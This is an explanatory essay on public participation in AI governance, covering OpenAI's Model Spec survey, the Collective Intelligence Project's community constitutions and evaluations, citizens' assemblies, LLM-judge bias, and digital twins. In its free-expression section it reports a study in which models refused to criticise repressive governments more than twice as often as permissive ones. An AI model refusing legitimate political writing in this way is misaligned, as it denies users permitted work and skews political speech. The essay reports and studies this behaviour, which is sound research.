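Public input has had a clearer effect on OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted changes based on some of the disagreements. OpenAI ran the survey itself and decided which changes to make. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in further public feedback of this kind, but it also describes the Spec as an evolving document, so a change made in 2025 may not last.

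According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, these documents affect which data a model trains on, which examples developers show it and which behaviour they reward. Lawfare also objects that the labs write them in private and enforce them without outside oversight. OpenAI's survey brought some public input into the writing, but it didn't add outside oversight of the enforcement.

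### Community Models

According to *Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used Polis and group-aware consensus again for its community models, in which a group writes its own constitution. The software applies the constitution each time someone asks a question, whereas Collective Constitutional AI changed a model through training. The model compares the question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. This works with any open-source model, so a community doesn't need a company's permission.

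CIP describes three groups that used it. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions before outside ones. The Second Life Project, a group for people returning from long prison terms, wanted somewhere to ask questions safely, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear. Under the project's constitution, the model should recommend speaking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would have been unlikely to identify that need.

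All three groups finished their constitutions, but people then made little use of the models. CIP's explanation is that "anyone can prompt their way to what they need" from a personal chatbot. At least for personal use, this weakens Agnew's claim that users can't solve their problems with AI individually. CIP now thinks the method would suit AI that a school district, hospital or court imposes on people, because people can't change those systems with a better prompt. But a hospital's leaders would first have to agree to follow the constitution, so communities would have less control over these systems than they had over the chatbots, which they could ignore.

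### How much authority each process transferred

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed to a democratic process on a given subject. They place Collective Constitutional AI at Level 1. The other placements here apply their definitions to CIP's processes.

| Level | What the democratic process does | CIP's processes |
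|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | |
| 1 | Informs the authority's decision | OpenAI risk assembly, Collective Constitutional AI, and Global Dialogues when a decision-maker uses them |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance | |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Community Models, for a group's own chatbot |
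| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions | |
| 5 | Also controls when and how people use such processes | |

Taiwan's assembly on information integrity in March 2024 probably belongs at Level 1 too. The Collective Intelligence Project says Taiwan's digital ministry used the project's methods there to shape national policy, but doesn't say the government had to adopt the results. Community Models fit Level 3 only roughly, because members' votes decide what goes into the constitution but can't override every limit of the underlying model.

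Moving up a level can be fairly simple. Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how to merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles. A binding promise to adopt the result could have raised it to Level 3. Either step would have left the researchers with fewer of the decisions in the earlier table.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding vote would oblige a company to act on the result even if participants had misunderstood the question. A high-level process may also not be designed to represent the public. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, wasn't, yet it reaches Level 4, while Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative and reach only Level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess who took part, how well informed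 they were and whether others trust the process.

### Leverage without authority

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) mostly works at Level 1 and argues that the public can still have leverage there. In its review of 2025, CIP says it wants to embed tests based on public priorities in "the incentives of labs and governments". If a health ministry refused to buy any model that failed such a test, for example, developers would have a reason to improve their models even if no public vote required it. Partnerships also give CIP a hearing that a protest group might not get.

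Critics reply that a company which chooses the question and can ignore the answer has given up very little power. The OpenAI assembly partly supports this criticism. CIP designed the question, but Ahmad liked it because companies could act on it, and OpenAI remained free to decide what to do with the answers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. If Austin is right that those in charge can disregard such majorities, publishing more evidence of public opinion may not be enough to influence them.

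*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that only founders independent of the industry can write rules that bind the powerful. CIP would struggle to meet that standard because it has industry partners and funders.

Governments can also ignore public input. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied official consultations on AI in Australia, which received 510 submissions, the United States, which received 326, and Colombia, which received 73. Policymakers did not appear responsive to the submissions in any of these countries. If governments took over from companies, they would still need an obligation to respond.

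CIP's best evidence of leverage would be decisions that its work had changed. It says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI Safety Institutes used findings from Global Dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It also says that governments on three continents used them in advisory reports and procurement planning, and that its tests influenced model tuning and release decisions. The review doesn't name a model, report or purchase that changed as a result, or quote any of these organisations confirming the claims. Companies rarely discuss such decisions in public, so the claims may still be true, but for now the only evidence for them is CIP's own account.

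The labs have confirmed less than this. OpenAI confirmed that it took part in the risk assembly and agreed with it about overreliance. Anthropic researchers co-wrote the paper on Collective Constitutional AI, and the company said in its policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that public input could reveal blind spots in a model's design. The clause in Claude's training is the most concrete effect on a released model.

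CIP also says that it staffed two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, one on societal impacts and one on AI and democracy. This probably gave CIP's staff real influence, but not the people who answer its surveys.

### Landemore's case for an independent assembly

In August 2026, Landemore proposed that AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people about what AI should be for. Online deliberations and then citizens' assemblies would refine the results. No court could enforce the resulting principles, but violating them might harm the reputations of governments and companies, as violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can.

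A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argued for an assembly independent of both AI labs and national governments, this time to help set the pace of AI development. She wrote the essay with CIP's Audrey Tang, so the call for independence came partly from within CIP's circle.

Their argument begins with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had both just said that the leading labs should pace their work. Landemore and Tang compare the labs' situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. All would prefer a share of the stag, yet a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go for the hare. The stag is a shared slowdown that makes AI safer, and the hare is the lead a lab or country gets by racing ahead.

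Suppose a shared slowdown is worth twice as much to a lab as a lead, and that slowing down is worth nothing if any rival races. The lab should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all the others will too is more than 50 per cent. If it has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 85 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is about 44 per cent (0.85⁵), so the lab will race even though it would prefer that nobody did.

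Landemore and Tang argue that the way out is assurance, which needs both verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But if the labs engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, rival labs have little reason to trust the findings, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to no lab or government could be a credible witness.

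Ordinary citizens can't inspect a model themselves, so the assembly would still depend on technical evaluators. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that an assembly would be better suited to setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

An independent assembly could ask whatever it liked, including whether to build a system at all, a question CIP's moderators ruled out in 2023. But a company had agreed to listen to CIP's assembly, and an independent one might have no such agreement. Landemore and Tang answer that the labs would want the assurance an independent assembly offered. That depends on whether the race is a stag hunt, in which each lab would rather slow down if it knew that all its rivals were doing so. If a lab would still rather have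 the lead, assurance would give it no reason to wait, and someone would have to compel it.

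## AI tests built from public and community input

Agnew wants to turn public input into evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how an AI model behaves. A developer that nobody can force to follow public opinion may still care how its model scores on a test. Agnew writes that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is using people's views from Global Dialogues as "ground truth" for these tests. In machine learning, ground truth is the set of known correct answers that researchers use to mark a model's output, such as the actual species in each photograph when a model labels birds.

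Agnew's reason is that AI systems increasingly simulate people's responses, and someone has to check whether the simulations are accurate. A benchmark made from real answers could show which communities a model systematically misrepresents. "Ground truth" is the right term when a model predicts what people would say, because their actual answers are the correct ones. The term fits less well when people set a standard for how a model should behave, because even if a thousand people agree on what a fair answer about abortion looks like, it still makes sense to ask whether they are right.

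### How a Weval test works

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP)'s *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* divides evaluations into tests of capability (such as mathematics), risk (such as misuse), and performance in a particular setting. CIP thinks the last kind is underdeveloped. For example, domestic violence support networks in Mexico need to know whether a model can keep up sensitive counselling in Spanish, which the usual benchmarks don't measure.

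Weval lets such groups write their own tests. According to Weval's documentation, a contributor writes a "blueprint", a text file containing prompts for the models and a list of what a good answer should do. People who can't program can draft one in an editor on the website and try it on live models for free. One example prompt in the documentation for Weval's software is about how Beejamrut, a fertiliser made from cow dung and urine, can benefit farmers compared with chemical fertilisers. A good answer should identify it as an organic bio-fertiliser and explain its benefits for soil health and sustainability.

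Weval sends the prompt to a set of models. Two other AI models, by default Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-120b, then judge how well each answer meets each criterion, on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and Weval combines their scores. An answer that got 1 for identifying the fertiliser and 0.5 for a thin explanation of its benefits would score 0.75 if the two criteria counted equally. Contributors can give some criteria more weight and add exact checks that need no AI judge, such as whether a particular word appears. Weval publishes the results on a public dashboard and reruns tests automatically, so contributors can see if a new version of a model does worse.

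The fertiliser example also shows how much an evaluation depends on its contributor. A model that called the evidence for Beejamrut weak could lose marks on the second criterion, whether or not it was right. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that a large number of evaluations will help. Its *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* argues that developers can dismiss a single evaluation but not hundreds that together reveal a gap. This argument is more convincing if the contributors work independently and check one another's criteria than if they all start from the same template.

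Some community tests have found clear weaknesses in AI models. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups tested models on practical civic questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. In October 2026, the Project published a guest essay about a benchmark on Women, Peace and Security, the United Nations agenda on women's role in preventing and ending conflict. According to its title, models know what the agenda is but "Just Don't Bring It Up Unprompted".

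### Political bias in the United States

For its test of political bias, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a deliberative process with about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. They identified truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as shared principles, and the process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. CIP reports over 70 per cent consensus across political groups on what counts as bias. The participants supplied the standard, but in its review of the project CIP doesn't explain who turned their views into criteria, who judged the models' answers or how any model scored.

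AI companies usually write such standards themselves. Anthropic asks a model for help with a contentious topic from two opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and has an AI grader check whether it helped equally with both. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of prompts that runs from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Both methods are sensible, but anyone who suspects a company of bias also has reason to distrust how it defines bias.

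Test writers can also misjudge what the other side believes. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a test that treated "yes" as the right-wing answer to whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, because most Republicans would disagree. A panel that included Republicans would probably have caught the mistake.

Researchers can also skip the written criteria and ask the public to judge the answers directly. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. In their assessments, one widely used model leaned left on 24 of 30 topics. The researchers caution that perceived slant is only one thing policymakers should consider, but their method gives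 a result for each model without relying on an AI judge.

### Samiksha in India

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built Samiksha with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* explains the need for it with an imagined case. A woman writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. CIP thinks this answer would pass most benchmarks, but a helpline counsellor might have given her a confidential number to call, and a legal group might have explained that she can get a protection order without jailing him.

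To collect realistic questions, the project interviewed civil society groups about what people in their fields might ask. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil*, which describes the pilot, says these groups are often best placed to offer local context and expertise. Karya's workers then expanded the collection to more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages. For a sample of the queries, they also judged the models by choosing the most appropriate of several answers. Samiksha now has more than 100,000 manual evaluations. Experts checked a representative sample and, according to CIP, broadly agreed with the workers.

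The communities had less control over the criteria, which CIP and its partners defined. One account lists clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness, and another adds safety, usefulness and local relevance. The civil society groups helped identify where criteria needed adjusting, but this still falls short of CIP's ideal, in which a small group of distant institutions no longer defines good performance. Neither account gives model scores or says how often experts and workers agreed, so readers can tell from Samiksha's published numbers how much work went into it, but not which model an Indian clinic should use.

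### Free expression in three countries

In October 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published lessons from a free expression evaluation it built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Joal Stein and Evan Hadfield wrote the post with CIP, so its conclusions aren't necessarily Agnew's. Public input is harder to combine here than in the American test because the three countries set different legal limits on speech. Indian law punishes some deliberate insults to religion that the US constitution protects. If people's views follow their countries' laws, averaging those views could produce a standard that none of the three countries accepts.

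Meta's Oversight Board has tested free expression in a way that avoids much of this problem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Suzor, a Board member, explains in *An Export We Don’t Want* that researchers asked ten models to write material critical of governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments, such as those of China and Saudi Arabia, as permissive ones, such as those of Japan and the UK. Experts could find this by counting refusals. Public input adds more when people disagree about whether the model should refuse.

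### How reliable are AI judges?

Weval's AI judges cost far less than Samiksha's human ones, but CIP's own research gives reasons for caution. For *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, CIP's founding engineer, Padolsey, tested about a dozen models. When eight of them chose repeatedly between two responses labelled A and B, they picked B about 61 per cent of the time. In one set-up, telling the judges to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points.

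The marking scheme also affected scores. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it judged clarity alone, but 4 when it judged other qualities at the same time. For the same text, a scale from 1 to 5 produced an average sexism score of 1.68, while a scale from A to E produced the equivalent of 3.17. Differences this large mean that a gap between two models on a leaderboard could come from the marking scheme.

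Padolsey recommends that testers:

- swap the order of responses and give them neutral labels;
- test every part of the judge's instructions, including any warning against bias;
- try several scales and orders of criteria;
- score each answer separately against clear criteria instead of ranking pairs;
- use a few judges whose biases differ.

Repeating a test averages out random variation but not a consistent bias, and adding judges doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Padolsey also warns against treating human judges as perfect. Weval already follows some of this advice, since its judges score answers against criteria and come from different developers. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) warns that judges may show position bias even when they score against written criteria.

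Leniency may be a bigger problem for Weval. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a National University of Singapore study, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96 per cent of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25 per cent of the time. If Weval's judges credited 96 per cent of the criteria that an answer met and 75 per cent of those it failed, a model that met 80 per cent of the criteria would score about 92 per cent, and one that met 50 per cent about 86 per cent. A 30-point difference in quality would shrink to about 6 points. Majority voting barely helped in the Singapore study, cutting the worst error from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected cut it to 2.8 per cent.

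Other evidence is more favourable. The research organisation RAND found that an AI grader with a single set of marking instructions sometimes matched or beat non-expert humans at less than a thousandth of the cost. But graders consistently did worse when RAND split up the criteria, which is a reason to check Weval's method of scoring each criterion separately. Political tests need particular care. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 of Anthropic's prompts, it disagreed with the original grader most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

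Many of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer judges may be better. But Weval's default judges are open models from mid-2025. CIP could test these judges on the answers that Samiksha's workers have already judged and publish the rate of agreement.

### Does agreement make a test valid?

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its judges are perfect. The political bias project found agreement on what should count as bias, but people who agree that answers should be truthful and neutral can still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is either. CIP could check this by having liberals and conservatives separately mark the same answers against the same 107 criteria. If their marks differed widely, that would suggest they had agreed on the wording of the criteria but interpreted it differently.

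The prompts also have to resemble what people ask. The LessWrong post disputes a claim that ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning argument 80 per cent of the time. When the post's author asked under realistic conditions, ChatGPT usually gave both sides. Dai describes a related trade-off that Serina Chang raised at the Berkeley workshop. Chat records show how people use a model but not why, or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about those things in a structured study, but the setting is less natural. Weval's contributors write their own scenarios, so they control what they test but can be less sure that their prompts are typical.

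Community input is most useful for deciding what to test. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* argues that social context shapes how AI systems turn out in practice, and recommends involving people with direct experience of that context. An engineer might never think to test whether a model can help a woman who wants safety but not a prosecution. Community input makes a test more relevant, but someone still has to show that a higher score means better help. The Collective Intelligence Project evidently recognizes that it may not, because it titled an April 2026 post "When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses".

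### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

Agnew's idea of public views as ground truth applies most directly to digital twins. Their post describes CIP's early efforts to test digital twins, and Hadfield later introduced the full method with CIP. Hadfield also presented the method to the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) at a February 2026 webinar, which is listed in WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*.

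The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives the example of urban American women aged 18 to 25. The tester tells a model that 70 per cent of this group found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and that 40 per cent were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must then predict how the group's answers will divide on a question it hasn't seen, about bonds with AI chatbots. CIP compares the prediction with the participants' answers to test whether the model is accurate, adapts to new information about a group, and does equally well for different populations.

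CIP's introduction names no formula for the comparison. As a simple illustration, suppose a model predicts that 50 per cent of a group will say "acceptable", 30 per cent "neutral" and 20 per cent "unacceptable", and the real figures are 40, 30 and 30. Half the sum of the differences gives:

½ (|50 − 40| + |30 − 30| + |20 − 30|) = 10 percentage points

A score such as this 10-point error means little without a baseline. Assigning a third to each answer, with no information about the group, would give an error of only 6.7 points. The formula also ignores the order of the answers. If the real figures were 40, 40 and 20, the error would still be 10 points, although counting neutral people as approving is a less serious mistake than counting opponents as approving.

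People's actual answers can also be unreliable, because Global Dialogues has few participants in many narrow groups. If only 20 people from a group took part, even a model that predicted the group's true split of 50, 30 and 20 percent would miss the sample's answers by about 12 points on average. Using broader groups would make the answers more reliable but hide some of the differences that the framework should reveal. Because the data are public, a newer model may also have been trained on the answers. Testing models before each new set of data is released would prevent this.

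### How well digital twins predict people

The best independent evidence on twins comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They gave GPT-4.1 each American participant's answers to 500 questions, then compared people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, which is equivalent to being one point off on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Random answers scored 63 per cent, so the twins were only about 12 percentage points better than chance.

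Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and party, were almost as accurate as twins given the full personal detail, and the difference was not statistically significant. The extra detail did improve correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also tend to give higher answers. In one case with an unusually large contrast, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. This can happen because guesses near the average are rarely far wrong, but they don't capture the differences between people. Even with all the detail, the average correlation across outcomes was only about 0.2.

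Peng and colleagues tested twins of individuals, while CIP's framework predicts groups, so a poor result for one doesn't prove that the other fails. But some findings concern whole populations. The twins estimated average opinion about as well as a poll of ten people would, and their answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A simulated public with too little variety would make a divided community look more united than it is. The twins also did worse on politics, and they were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, and newer models may narrow these gaps, so it would be useful to have a repeatable test to check whether they do.

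### Could simulated publics replace real ones?

Agnew wants public input to be fast and easy, and asking a model to simulate the public is faster than asking people. A company could quickly consult a large number of digital twins and announce that the public approved. CIP says in its introduction that the framework could allow "scalable deliberation", in which representative models explore policy issues and look for consensus. CIP should therefore consider seriously that its test may make it easier to stop asking people.

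The twins may be wrong, especially about people whom companies and governments already overlook. The Collective Intelligence Project says it built the framework for this reason, and calls verification "the bedrock" for any later use. It gives the example of a government that simulates rural voters' reactions to a climate policy and provokes a backlash because the model represents them badly. Organisations are already starting to use such simulations, so measuring their errors is better than trusting them without checking. The test also needs new answers from real people, because a twin that predicted last year's opinions well may miss a change of mind.

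The other objection would hold even if the twins were perfectly accurate. Even if you can always predict how your sister will vote, you can't cast her vote for her. She might change her mind, and the decision is hers in any case. Anyone who thinks people have a right to a say would therefore not accept accurate twins as a substitute. CIP's reply doesn't answer this objection, because checking a twin's accuracy can't show that the person agreed to be represented by it. In its introduction, CIP also sets no pass mark for a twin and names no decisions that require real people.
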